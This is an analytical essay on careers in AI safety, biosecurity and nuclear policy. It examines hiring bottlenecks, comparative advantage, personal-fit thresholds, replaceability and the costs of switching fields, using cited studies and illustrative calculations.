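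A rate of 5.7% is also not low for online hiring. The payroll company Deel received 1.3 million applications last year and hired 2,900 people, or about 0.2% (Semafor, *Some job seekers have worse odds than Harvard applicants*, 2026).

The best evidence against a glut of suitable applicants is that fellowships leave places unfilled. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many admit fewer people than they have room for. Their organisers presumably thought the next applicant wasn't good enough, although selection is so unreliable that they may have been too strict.

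Many of the applicants aren't beginners, either. The share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over the four MATS rounds before summer 2026, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The comparison leaves out summer 2026 because that round's education figures cover only three-quarters of applicants.

### Too few supervisors

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them about technical work. They said the field has many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. So even organisations with money to spare hire people who can choose their own research questions and work with little help.

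A bad hire uses up scarce supervision, so managers rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. A fellowship is therefore partly a long period in which mentors can assess a potential hire. When MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 21 with getting them a reference from a mentor.

AI tools have raised the standard expected of juniors. Teichman's interviewees told him that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and leave somebody else to rewrite it. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good judgement about what to research. Most technical groups still want people who can run experiments quickly, but a student who trains only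 for that could find fewer jobs available within a few years.

Teichman's findings are a summary of impressions rather than a statistical study. MATS also chose whom to interview, and it raises money to train researchers, so it has an interest in the conclusion that the field needs better training. MATS has not formally checked how well the forecasts in its similar 2024 study held up.

Job adverts fit his account, though. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so more than four jobs may have been open to juniors.

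Far more people finish fellowships each year than the field seems to add. About 80% of the fellows who went through MATS before 2025 later worked on AI safety. If the same were true of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish a fellowship in 2026, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than doubling the workforce of about 1,100 that McAleese counted in September 2025. His trends imply a gain of only about 280 a year. Some people finish two fellowships and his count misses many organisations, but correcting for both probably wouldn't close the gap. The field's surplus is probably of people who have finished a fellowship and can't find a full-time job.

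Money alone can't remove this surplus quickly. Suppose each supervisor trains three juniors at a time, training takes three years, and half of the juniors then become supervisors. Two supervisors would become five after three years, so the number of supervisors would grow by at most about 36% a year, however much donors give. If every organisation hires only people who need no training, which is sensible for each of them individually, the number of supervisors grows much more slowly and the shortage lasts longer.

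How much an extra person adds therefore depends on their seniority. If a newcomer can supervise three fellows who would otherwise have had no job, the field gains four people's work. Another junior person may add almost nothing until someone has time to supervise them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers, heads of operations, information security specialists and grantmakers as scarce, as well as researchers who supervise. It cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants. If they handled all of the $1.85 billion that donors expect to commit in 2026, each would be responsible for $31–62 million. Jobs for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers consider almost none of them suitable. *AI safety is maturing* suggests that the field may be short of people with years of experience in operations, management or policy, but not of motivated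 junior generalists.

AI safety groups may have caused part of this shortage. They want managers with long experience who also care deeply about risks from AI, and few people meet both conditions. A commenter on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organisers, and suggested that AI safety groups were looking in the wrong places. If they recruited more widely, they would need to compete less with biosecurity for the same few managers.

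### Biosecurity needs founders

Coefficient Giving, the main funder of biosecurity, believes that the field has money and ideas but too few people to use them. It expects to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026, and has noticed that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for money. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, written by a member of its staff, lists projects that need someone to take charge of them, including stockpiling protective equipment, designing home-made clean rooms and finding people to lead other projects. With Coefficient's support, Renaissance Philanthropy has opened a programme for people who can turn existing ideas into large proposals. Oxford Biosecurity Group has started a database of people who want to lead projects or found organisations. Most of these calls for people come from one funder and its partners, so they are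 weaker evidence of a shortage than the same number of independent calls would be.

Young people trying to enter the field, by contrast, can find courses and research projects lasting two or three months but struggle to find full-time jobs afterwards. Well-known fellowships ask for a graduate degree or several years' experience, and small non-profits are too busy to train beginners. One engineering student who hoped to build disease sensors found more than 300 applicants for each job they looked at on LinkedIn. Such numbers aren't unique to the field, though. Deel received about 450 applications for each person it hired.

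The jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised in 2025 are better evidence. Its job board listed 287 biosecurity roles that year.

| Experience wanted | Roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 4 years | 44 | 15% |
| 1–4 years | 69 | 24% |
| 1–9 years | 31 | 11% |
| 5 years or more | 133 | 46% |
| Several levels | 10 | 3% |

At least 144 of the roles, or half, were open to people with less than five years' experience. But employers may fill a job advertised at two years' experience with someone who has ten, and they ask for a doctorate for some junior roles.

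Few of these jobs can have been in catastrophic biosecurity. The listings far outnumber the 160 or so people Bakerlee counted, so they must include much broader work on disease. If one in five concerned the worst pandemics, there were about 57 such jobs that year, and perhaps 29 of them were open to people with less than five years' experience.

Funders can struggle to find people while applicants struggle to find jobs, because funders want people who will create jobs and most applicants want jobs that already exist. Someone who can plan a respirator stockpile, negotiate with manufacturers and hire a team has a good chance of getting a grant. A recent graduate who would be useful on that team has nowhere to apply until somebody starts it, so recruiting more founders may be the best way to help juniors into biosecurity.

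Abbey knew of only one group that worked exclusively on bringing people into biosecurity, but more training for juniors is coming. MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, along with one for founders and field-builders. Organisers of research programmes already find that mentors' time is their tightest limit. Biosecurity has so few experienced people that it could soon have a surplus of trained juniors, as AI safety does.

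### Two nuclear job markets

Nuclear policy non-profits have few openings at any level. *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field* (Manning, 2026) describes them as "generally not hiring much these days". Manning wrote it during a fellowship at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Teams often have only one or two members under 27, and he decided against calling for more junior posts because the money for salaries would be hard to find. His evidence is anecdotal, but it fits what one would expect after MacArthur's exit. The nuclear donors' consortium could afford only a small part of the promising work proposed to it, so people with projects in this field are waiting for money.

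Manning also worries that isolation and burnout will drive out the few young people who get into nuclear policy. If they leave, in ten or fifteen years the field will have the same shortage of senior staff that AI safety has now, and new money will be harder to use.

The government market is much larger. *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026) is a study of the American nuclear security workforce for the Stimson Center, a think tank, funded by NNSA, the agency that builds US warheads. About 18% of the staff at NNSA and its sites, or 11,000 people, could already retire, while more than half of the staff have spent less than five years at their site. A 2020 NNSA study concluded that the agency itself would need 2,369 federal employees by 2026, but its 2026 budget request planned for only 2,003.

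The hardest people to find are mid-career specialists and those who can protect the computers that control physical equipment. Guards are easier to recruit. The Navy had filled 95% of the posts in the branch that guards its nuclear weapons by January 2026, and Air Force officials estimated a similar figure for their nuclear security posts. Remote sites, slow promotion, security clearances and moral doubts about nuclear weapons put people off.

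Most of these jobs have little to do with lowering the risk of nuclear war. NNSA spends almost nine times as much on weapons as on nonproliferation and counterterrorism, and many of the military posts are for guards. Good guards make theft and sabotage less likely, and supporters of deterrence would say that maintaining warheads also lowers the risk of war. But someone who wants to make war between great powers less likely would do better in arms control, verification or nuclear policy, and a shortage of guards or warhead engineers is not evidence that those fields have openings.

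In civilian nuclear power, experts see a need for security expertise that employers don't pay to meet. Specialists told McAllister that companies developing new reactors tend to treat security as an extra, and only a few include security experts in their design teams. For years, colleges have considered offering a certificate in nuclear security, but weak demand from industry has held them back. A student who expects these experts' concern to translate into jobs could easily end up without one.

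### Why neglected fields have few vacancies

Freeman and Van Reenen's workforce equation also gives a field's vacancies. If a field of K people loses a share δ of them each year and grows by a share g, the number of vacancies in a year is

(δ + g) × K

The table assumes that 10% of people leave each year. AI safety's growth rate roughly matches McAleese's trends, and the other growth rates are invented.

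| Field | People | Yearly growth | Vacancies a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, outside governments and AI companies | 1,150 | 25% | About 400 |
| Catastrophic biosecurity | 160 | 25% | 56 |
| Nuclear non-profits, stable | 300 | 0% | 30 |
| Nuclear non-profits, shrinking | 300 | −5% | 15 |

On these assumptions, AI safety has about four times as many people as stable nuclear non-profits, but about 13 times as many vacancies. Neglect reduces the number of vacancies as well as the number of workers, because a vacancy exists only when somebody has decided to pay for a post. A neglected field may therefore have far too few workers for the size of its problem and still have more applicants than posts.

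The argument from neglectedness applies most directly to people who would enlarge a field, because the formula for marginal value gives the good done when a field gains a whole extra person. Someone who wins one of 30 existing nuclear posts, or a junior who takes one of AI safety's few supervised posts, adds only the difference between their work and that of the runner-up, who would otherwise have taken the job. A founder who raises money that would not otherwise have gone to the field does enlarge it, as does a researcher who brings their own grant.

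Donors can create vacancies directly. At about $140,000 per person, the $3 million a year that Todd suggested for nuclear work would pay for 21 more people. Hiring them would raise vacancies at stable nuclear non-profits from 30 to 51 that year.

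## When do comparative advantage and personal fit justify staying in another field?

Personal fit is how productive a person would be in a role compared with a typical person in it. Someone should stay outside AI safety if they are productive enough in their current field to outweigh the extra good a typical person does in AI safety. They may also have reason to stay because of comparative advantage, which means being better suited to one role than another, relative to the other people available. This applies if somebody else could do the AI safety job almost as well, while nobody else could do the person's current job.

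### A virologist and an engineer

Suppose a virologist and an engineer would do these amounts of good a year (the numbers are invented).

| | Biosecurity | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 6 | 8 |
| Engineer | 1 | 7 |

If each field has one post to fill, the virologist should take the biosecurity post and the engineer the AI safety post. Together they would do 13 units of good, compared with 9 if they swapped. The virologist would do more good in AI safety than in biosecurity, and she would be better at AI safety than the engineer. But she gives up only 2 units by choosing biosecurity, while the engineer would give up 6 by doing the same.

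If both fields had unlimited posts and constant returns, both people should work on AI and do 15 units. In between, the answer depends on how much less a second AI post is worth than the first. If the virologist takes the better post, the two of them do

8 + 7d

where d is the value of work in the second post as a share of what the same work would be worth in the first. This is more than 13 only if d is above 5/7, or about 71%.

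Comparative advantage is a reason to stay in another field only if that field has work that needs doing and AI jobs are either scarce or become less valuable as more people join. A botanist may be the world's best at diagnosing tulip viruses and bad at everything else, but that is not a reason to keep doing it if the world has enough healthy tulips.

### From trade to careers

The economist David Ricardo made comparative advantage famous in 1817. In his example, Portugal needs 80 workers to make a certain amount of wine and 90 to make a certain amount of cloth, while England needs 120 and 100. Portugal is better at both. The two countries need 390 workers if each makes both goods, but only 360 to make the same total if Portugal makes all the wine and England all the cloth.

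Merchants can find this arrangement without anybody planning it, because prices make it profitable. Nobody pays people according to how much they lower extinction risk, so people choosing careers have to work out the best arrangement some other way. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives three conditions under which this is worth trying: returns diminish or roles depend on each other (as events depend on marketing), people's skills are a poor match for what the community needs, and people respond to one another's choices. The last condition fails if, for example, the engineer has already signed a contract for the only biosecurity post, and the virologist should then take the AI post.

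In effective altruism's early days, people could compare the world with and without their own choice and treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed. 80,000 Hours argued in *The value of coordination* (2016) that this breaks down in a community of thousands who adjust to one another. *Doing good together*, also from 80,000 Hours, applies the point to someone with a medical background who thinks AI is a bigger risk than pandemics. Reasoning as an individual, they might retrain in machine learning, but 80,000 Hours would rather they asked who in the community is best placed to work on pandemics. Greg Lewis, a doctor, chose biosecurity partly because few other researchers in the movement had medical training.

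Comparative advantage is easiest to judge with two people and two jobs. When 80,000 Hours was new, Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each considering whether to run it or to earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt would earn more, so Todd became chief executive. With hundreds of people and jobs, nobody can compare every arrangement, so 80,000 Hours suggests that people start with the job where they would individually do the most good and adjust only if they have evidence about other people.

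Denise Melchin extended the idea to people who disagree about which cause matters most, in *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018). In one example, Allison cares most about farm animals but has a doctorate in machine learning, while Bettina cares most about AI but is an economist who has campaigned for farm animals. If each works on the other's preferred cause, both causes benefit. Melchin concluded that people should be more willing to work on a problem they don't rank first.

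Comparative advantage can justify not switching to AI more easily for someone in biosecurity than for someone in farm animal welfare. One commenter worked on biosecurity because of comparative advantage, despite thinking AI was the bigger risk. The commenter noted that people who care about the far future tend to rate both problems highly, so a modest difference in skills can be reason enough to choose one over the other. If someone thinks AI matters a million times more than animal welfare, no difference in skills would be large enough to justify working on animal welfare.

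Another commenter objected that people who share the same values don't need the concept of comparative advantage, because each should take the job that does the most good at the margin, and in a large field adding one person hardly changes how much good the next can do. For example, the hundredth operations manager adds almost as much as the ninety-ninth. This is mostly right for AI safety. With 1,450 people and logarithmic returns, each newcomer lowers the value of the next by less than 0.1%, so d in the example would be almost exactly 1, and the virologist and the engineer should both join if both can get posts. Comparative advantage matters more when there is only one post to fill, such as the leadership of a respirator project.

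Swaps like Allison and Bettina's are also hard to undo. If Bettina gives up after five years, Allison has spent those years building expertise that may be of little use in helping farm animals. Most people will never find a partner with the right skills, so Melchin suggested that a donor could instead compensate the cause that loses a worker.

Comparative advantage can also disappear as other people arrive. Somebody who becomes an operations manager because of a shortage may find a few years later that better managers have joined and that it is too late to become a researcher. It isn't clear whether this will happen to biologists. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population, so it recommends skills that are rare in that population, including knowledge of biological risks. But a commenter on Melchin's post pointed out that universities produce about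 as many biologists as mathematicians and computer scientists, while the community probably needs five to ten times as many people on AI as on biosecurity. If so, biologists will be the easier group to recruit later.

### The threshold for personal fit

Even if nobody else's choice matters, an unusually productive person can have good reason to stay. Let k be the good a typical person does in AI safety divided by the good a typical person does in the other field. Personal fit multiplies these averages, as 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* explains, so someone should stay if

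fit in the other field ÷ fit in AI safety > k

A person who would be as productive as a typical person in AI safety has a fit of 1 there, so they should stay in their own field if they are more than k times as productive as a typical person in it. The table gives this threshold for several cases, assuming logarithmic returns and equal tractability. The biosecurity rows use Cotra's estimates of the risks. The nuclear row assumes a 1% existential risk from nuclear war and a 25% risk from AI, and counts only people outside governments and AI companies.

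| Present field and assumptions | Fit needed to stay, if typical in AI safety | Fit needed, if twice as productive as typical in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, risks of 20% and 3%, 1,100 people in AI safety | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| Biosecurity, 25% and 2%, 1,450 people | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Biosecurity, 25% and 2%, 1,100 people | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Biosecurity, 30% and 1%, 1,100 people | 4.4 | About 9 |
| Nuclear security | 5–8 | 9–16 |

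On Cotra's middle estimates, a biosecurity specialist who is twice as productive as her typical colleague should therefore stay in biosecurity, unless she would also be well above average in AI safety. To justify staying in her field, a nuclear specialist needs a much larger advantage, or a good reason to think that nuclear war is a bigger risk or nuclear work more tractable than the table assumes.

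The threshold also extends Ricardo's argument to many people. If a community calculated the ratio of each member's fit in biosecurity to their fit in AI safety, the best split would put members with ratios above k in biosecurity and the rest in AI safety. As people moved between the fields, k would change.

### How much people differ

In many ordinary jobs, the most productive tenth of workers account for about a quarter of all output, or about 2.5 times the average per person, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). In a study of leading figures in a range of fields, the top tenth accounted for about half of all contributions, or five times the average per person. Start-ups are more extreme still, with about 1% of founders holding 80% of the total equity in a sample from the investor Y Combinator.

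On these figures, people in the top tenth would usually pass the middle threshold for biosecurity, even in an ordinary job. They could reach the nuclear threshold only in work where output is very unequal. But all these figures describe past results, which can be very unequal even when everyone had the same chance, as in a lottery. A career decision should therefore depend on how much of the difference somebody could have predicted.

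Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people in 28 scientific and artistic fields. They modelled the impact of each paper, film, song or book as

impact = Q × p

where Q is fixed for each person and p is a fresh draw of luck for each work. On a logarithmic scale, luck varied more than Q in every field. It accounted for 52% of the variation in theoretical computer science and 55–56% in astronomy.

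One famous paper is weak evidence of fit, but a long record is much stronger evidence because luck tends to average out. If luck accounts for 52% of the variation between single papers, it accounts for only about 10% of the variation between people's ten-paper averages, as long as luck on each paper is independent of luck on the others.

Past success in a field may not be strong evidence of lasting personal fit. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured the impact of programmers' work by how many other software packages came to depend on it. Programmers who had one success tended to have others, but a lasting personal factor explained only about a fifth of this persistence. The rest behaved like momentum, in which one success helps the next for a while before the effect fades.

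Ibrahim and Zaki think the lasting factor includes visibility and position as well as ability. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) goes further and suggests that Q mostly measures skill at marketing, because its correlation with winning a Nobel Prize is only 0.19. That is weak evidence, since so few scientists win the prize that even a good measure of quality would correlate poorly with it. But if part of a nuclear expert's record comes from being well known in Washington, that part is a reason to stay in nuclear policy and is little evidence of how good she would be elsewhere.

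How predictable people look also depends on the measure. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes When They Move Up* (2024) found that scientists who published a lot early in their careers tended to keep doing so, and that those who published very little early on had little chance of becoming top publishers. Impact is harder to forecast. Many forecasts use the h-index (a scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each), which can never fall, so part of any prediction is just the h-index the scientist already has. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply when researchers tried to predict only the increase, and that the forecasts for early-career scientists were almost useless.

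Employers have the same trouble. In a review of a century of research on selection tests, the best method, a structured interview, had a correlation of only 0.42 with later performance. Suppose productivity is spread evenly around the average on a logarithmic scale. If a test with correlation r makes someone look F times as productive as average, their expected advantage is

F^r

With a correlation of 0.42, a person who looks four times as productive as average should expect to be about 1.8 times as productive, which is just enough to justify staying in biosecurity on Cotra's middle estimates. If a long record had a correlation of 0.8, a person with the same apparent advantage should expect to be about three times as productive. An established specialist can therefore rely on her apparent advantage much more than a student can.

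A good record is better evidence of personal fit than many years in a field. Years of relevant experience had a correlation of only 0.07 with performance. But employers can measure performance only among the people they hire, so the low correlation doesn't mean that someone with no training in virology would do as well as a virologist.

### Replaceability

So far, k has assumed that a newcomer enlarges the field. In a competitive post, the next candidate would do much of the same work, which is what people mean by replaceability. But that candidate also goes on to do something else, so the person hired adds

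own work − next candidate's work + good the next candidate does instead

Suppose the virologist gets the only AI post instead of the engineer. She does 8 units there, where he would have done 7. If he then takes the biosecurity post, he does 1 unit, so her decision adds 8 − 7 + 1 = 2. If she had taken the biosecurity post, which would otherwise have stayed empty, she would have added 6. The difference of 4 units equals the difference between 13 and 9 in the original example.

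If the engineer would instead find another AI job where he did 7 units, moving would add 8, so she should move. She would break even if his next job were worth 5 units. She should also apply the formula to her current job. If another virologist could take it over and do almost as well, staying adds much less than 6.

The gap between the best candidate and the next best depends on how widely ability varies. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested this by simulating randomly drawn applicants. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrank quickly as more people applied. When ability was log-normal, like income, and varied widely enough, the gap grew with more applicants, making the best one harder to replace. Hiring errors made the gap smaller in practice.

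In the same model, however, the last person hired is easier to replace when an employer hires many people at once. With a log-normal distribution, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Someone who barely gets into a large fellowship such as MATS is therefore probably much more replaceable than the head of a new institute.

The spreadsheet contains no data about real applicants. A survey asked leaders in effective altruism how much more their first choice for a post was worth than their second. The median answers were $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. These are the employers' own guesses, and one critic doubted that the gap could be so much larger than in other professions, but the guesses are consistent with the shortage of experienced people in AI safety.

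Career advice used to give more weight to replaceability. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) used it as one argument for taking a well-paid job and donating money rather than working for a charity, because the money would probably not have gone to charity otherwise, while someone else would have taken the charity job. Early on, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that people do almost no good directly in a job that others want.

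In 2015, 80,000 Hours apologised for overstating the importance of replaceability in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. If someone turns down a job, the employer may not find anyone else, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. A rejected candidate can also do good elsewhere. If someone's direct impact is large, the difference they make is still large even if half of that impact would have happened anyway.

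The work a displaced candidate does elsewhere matters less to someone with different priorities. *Replaceability with differing priorities* traces this effect through a chain in which each displaced person takes a job from somebody else. If only 10% of a community share the first person's top cause, the good done at the far end of a long chain might be worth only about a tenth as much by that person's standards. A rejected applicant for a specialist AI safety job will probably look for another one, so people who care about AI lose little. But if an operations job attracts people from every cause, the next candidate might go to an animal charity. The post concludes that such differences favour jobs that would otherwise stay empty. Many biosecurity projects have such an opening because they lack a founder.

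### Motivation and excuses

People also work less well when they don't believe in what they are doing. Someone with a fit of 2.2 in biosecurity and 1 in AI safety should stay in biosecurity if k is 1.8. But if she loses a fifth of her productivity because she keeps thinking she ought to be working on AI, her fit in biosecurity falls to 1.76 and she should switch. Motivation can also be a reason to stay, since a biologist who dislikes programming may never become as productive as a typical technical AI safety researcher.

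Melchin doubted that motivation was usually the real obstacle to working on a second-choice cause, because many effective altruists have already changed causes at least once. The commenter who worked on biosecurity was less confident, having earlier struggled with motivation in public health despite thinking the work was valuable. Both accounts are anecdotal, but people can test their own motivation with a short project before committing to years of work.

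Personal fit is also a convenient excuse for staying in a field, because people tend to be good at what they already do and to like what they are good at. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* recommends finding the highest-impact options first and then asking which of them fit. In a reply, Nick Laing said he thought this was very hard for people who have spent their adult lives on one cause, and that he would start by encouraging them to do more good on their present path. That approach may keep more people involved, but a nuclear specialist can't use it to judge whether she would do more good elsewhere.

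A researcher deciding whether to change fields should compare how productive she could be in each after training. If she compares ten years' practice in one with her first week in the other, almost any move will look bad. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* warns that attention to current skills can encourage a "fixed mindset". She should also compare her skills with those of people who work on existential risk. A virologist whose friends are all virologists may think her skills ordinary, although they are rare in that group.

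Employers know more than she does about the other applicants, so applying is one of the best tests. 80,000 Hours also suggests that people ask at least five others in a field to judge their chances, then average the answers. One rejection is weak evidence because selection is so unreliable, but several rejections and a poor trial project would be much better evidence for staying than a feeling that her present job suits her.

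## What does a nuclear or biosecurity specialist lose and gain by moving to AI?

A specialist who moves from nuclear policy or biosecurity to AI keeps her knowledge of government and her skill at negotiating, but much of her technical training and many of her contacts lose their value. She also does less good while she retrains. If retraining takes two years and she would then do 1.4 times as much good a year as she does now, she needs about six years of useful work ahead of her for moving to do more good than staying.

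### What transfers

Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raise a person's future impact. The table gives a rough judgement of how much of it a specialist keeps after moving to AI.

| Career capital | Value in AI policy | Value in technical AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how governments make decisions | High | Low |
| Skill at negotiating and drafting agreements | High | Low |
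| Security clearance | High in government, low in most non-profits | Low, except on secret projects |
| Reputation for good judgement | High among officials who know her | Low at first |
| Experience of treaty verification | Some, if countries agree to limit AI | Some, in designing ways to check the limits |
| Weapons physics or laboratory skill | Low, except where AI affects weapons or pathogens | Low, with the same exception |
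| Contacts in the old field | Some, mostly in government | Low |

Verification is the skill whose value in AI work is hardest to judge. Arms inspectors have long had to work out how rivals can check on each other without giving away secrets, and an AI treaty would raise the same problem. But an inspector's knowledge of missiles and bombers would be little help in checking what a data centre is doing. Laboratory skill is also useful, since a virologist can judge whether an AI model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, which most programmers can't do.

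Christopher Ford, a former Assistant Secretary of State, made a similar move into nuclear policy. In *Whither the U.S. Nuclear Policy Process?* (2025), he recalls leaving the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2003 to work on countries' compliance with arms control agreements. In 2017 he ran a White House office of 10 or 12 people that covered arms control, nuclear security, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and chemical and biological threats. Nobody can be an expert in all of these, so people in such jobs must rely heavily on general knowledge of how agencies work. Ford is only one successful case, though, and he moved between two parts of national security rather than into AI.

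Ford also gives a reason to think government experience has lost some of its value. He describes an administration that has cut the National Security Council to a skeleton staff and distrusts people with long careers in Washington. If he is right, a former official has less influence than she once would have had on both AI and nuclear policy, so this makes little difference to the choice between the two fields.

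### What changing field costs researchers

Most evidence on changing fields comes from scientists' papers. In *Adaptability and the pivot penalty in science and technology* (Nature, 2025), Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had, which they called the pivot penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) adds that scientists who changed research communities also had more trouble getting published. This seems to be partly because their expertise, reputation and contacts did not carry over.

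Changing field may not fully explain the pivot penalty. An unnamed reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. A field can gain from newcomers even if the average newcomer does worse than before. For example, physicists helped found molecular biology, and psychologists changed how economists think about decisions.

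People who change field early seem to lose much less. Xiang and colleagues examined 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a typical 15%. Having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower, on a four-point scale, reduced the chance by about the same amount.

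Once enrolled, the average student who had changed subject was about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time. These students published and were cited about as much as the others, but were no more likely to be among the top performers. The results probably understate what a biologist would lose by moving to AI, because one of the typical larger changes in the study, from physics to astronomy, is much smaller than a move from virology to machine learning.

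A recommendation from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty, although the result was statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures of distance. A virologist could get the same advantage by doing a joint project with an AI researcher before applying for jobs in AI.

Keeping to the same research direction can also reduce a researcher's impact when the subject is changing fast. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) looks at machine-learning researchers during the rise of deep learning after 2013. Those who kept to their old directions published more but had less impact, and the gap in impact grew gradually over the decade. However, these researchers only had to change direction within machine learning, so their experience supports biologists learning how AI is changing biology more than it supports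 them leaving biology.

Broad interests may make later moves easier. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) finds that, among 2,094 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019, those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed their research more. It recommends varied research when the future is uncertain. But the physicists' broad interests may not have caused the changes, because curious people probably both learn more widely and move more often.

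### How much money it takes to move a scientist

Funders can try paying biologists to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for topics it chooses. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these offers to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics.

Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change their research even slightly. He gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her most natural next project might be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a slightly less similar one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey version of HIV. She would need the prospect of about four times as much grant money to choose the less similar project. According to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018),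 an early version of the study estimated that such a change would take an extra $1 million a year, but the published summary gives no dollar figure.

Myers's lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024) put the elasticity at about 0.1, so a 10% rise in expected funding would shift a scientist's work by only about 1% on his scale of similarity. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) likewise reports that, in the raw data, scientists whose past work was extremely close to an offered topic were far more likely to apply, while the size of the budget mattered much less.

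These results don't give a price for moving a biologist into AI, because they measure how much money scientists will accept to change direction rather than how much their work suffers. Part of the cost is equipment. A single laboratory machine can cost more than $100,000, and a policy analyst doesn't need one. NIH staff also told Myers that they used these offers to fill gaps where the agency was funding nothing. Scientists may have avoided those topics because they found them unattractive, so some of the extra money may have made up for that rather than for the trouble of changing direction.

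Paying people to move may still be worthwhile. Scientists who won this money kept working in their new directions, and the grants produced at least as many papers as ordinary ones. Myers concludes that the offers may have attracted more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

### Why policy careers are different

Papers and citations measure policy work imperfectly. A good analyst may spend a year getting one sentence into a law, and no database will record her contribution. A scientist who changes field has to learn what is already known before she can add to it, while a former official may be useful in her first week because she knows which office is drafting a rule. But policy work depends more on personal trust than laboratory work does, so losing contacts could hurt an analyst more than a scientist.

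Wage studies cover a wider range of jobs. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that people with five years' experience in an occupation earn 12–20% more than similar people without it. Someone who gave up that premium would lose 11–17% of her pay. Years with the same employer or in the same industry make little difference once occupational experience is taken into account. A nuclear policy analyst who becomes an AI policy analyst has changed her subject but arguably not her occupation, so she might lose very little. A virologist who becomes a programmer would probably lose more.

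When people change jobs, their daily tasks seem to matter more than their job titles. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, found that skills are more portable than economists had thought, and that people tend to move to jobs with similar tasks. Skill at particular tasks accounted for up to 52% of wage growth. Their 2007 version of the paper attributed at least 40% of university graduates' wage growth over ten years to this skill. Graduates therefore have a lot to lose by moving to work with quite different tasks.

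Wages probably understate what some specialists lose by moving, because those who would lose most tend not to move. Pay is also a poor measure of how much someone lowers existential risk. But both studies support the view that a specialist loses much less by moving from nuclear policy to AI policy than by moving from a laboratory to technical AI research.

### When moving pays off

Suppose a specialist has H years of useful work left and needs L years to retrain. While retraining, she does a fraction *a* of the good she does now. Afterwards she does g times as much good each year as she does now. She does more good in total by moving if

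a × L + g × (H − L) > H

which means that g has to be greater than

(H − a × L) ÷ (H − L)

The table gives the lowest g that justifies each move. The retraining times are invented but plausible.

| Move | 3 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear policy to AI policy (one year at half her present output) | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Biology to technical AI safety (two years at a quarter) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
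| A new doctorate (four years with no output) | Never | 5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

Retraining time matters little with 20 years left, but with three it can decide whether a specialist should move. Suppose a biologist does 1 unit of good a year now and would do 2 a year in technical AI safety once retrained. If she stays for three years, she does 3 units. If she moves, she does half a unit in total during two years of retraining and 2 units in the third year, or 2.5 in all. She should stay, even though she would eventually do more good per year in AI safety.

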